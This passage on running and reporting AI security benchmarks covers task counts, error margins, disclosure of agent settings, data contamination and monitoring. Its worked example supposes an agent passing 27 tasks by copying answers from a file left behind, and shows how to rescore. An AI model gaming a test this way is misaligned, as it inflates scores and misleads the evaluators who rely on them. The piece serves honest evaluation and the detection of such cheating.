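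Many candidates will fail the checks. ExploitGym kept 185 of the 403 browser flaws it collected. At that rate, a test with 540 tasks would need nearly 1,200 candidates.

Suppose the agent passes 243 of the 540 tasks, or 45%. Reviewers discover that in 27 of the 243, it copied the answer from a file the team had forgotten to delete. Counting those 27 as failures gives 216 out of 540, or 40%, with a margin of error of about five points after allowing for the links between tasks. The 40% may be too low, since the agent might have solved some of the 27 without the file. The best remedy is to delete the file and rerun every task that contained it. If that isn't possible, the team should publish both scores and explain the difference.

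### What to disclose

Published scores for the same model can differ widely. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of the tasks in the original ExploitGym results, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a score of 25.95%. A different time limit, agent program or number of attempts could explain the gap, and readers need those details to know whether the scores are comparable.

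A report on a security benchmark should disclose:

- the exact model version, whether its safeguards were on, and how many tasks it refused
- the agent software, tools, time and spending limits, number of attempts, and how the attempts were combined into a score
- the source of the tasks, and their dates relative to the model's knowledge cut-off
- how the team removed duplicates and checked labels, with the error rate it found
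- what the agent could reach during the test, who reviewed the transcripts, and what outside monitoring was in place
- the number of tasks and the margin of error, for the whole test and for each main type of flaw
- the score before and after removing cheating and faulty tasks
- who paid for the test, who ran it, and whether outsiders can examine the tasks

Angulo and colleagues propose a short form that covers part of this list. For each of their five kinds of contamination, the tester enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The "unknown" option matters because outside testers usually can't inspect a company's training data, and without it they would be more likely to guess.

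Few reports come close to this standard. The team looked at the first capability score in each of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 13% fully described the agent software and budget, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination. The percentages are rough because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

The form also has a field for whether others can generate new tasks by the same method. Any fixed set of tasks will eventually leak or become too old to test new models, so a team that publishes its construction procedure lets others build a replacement.
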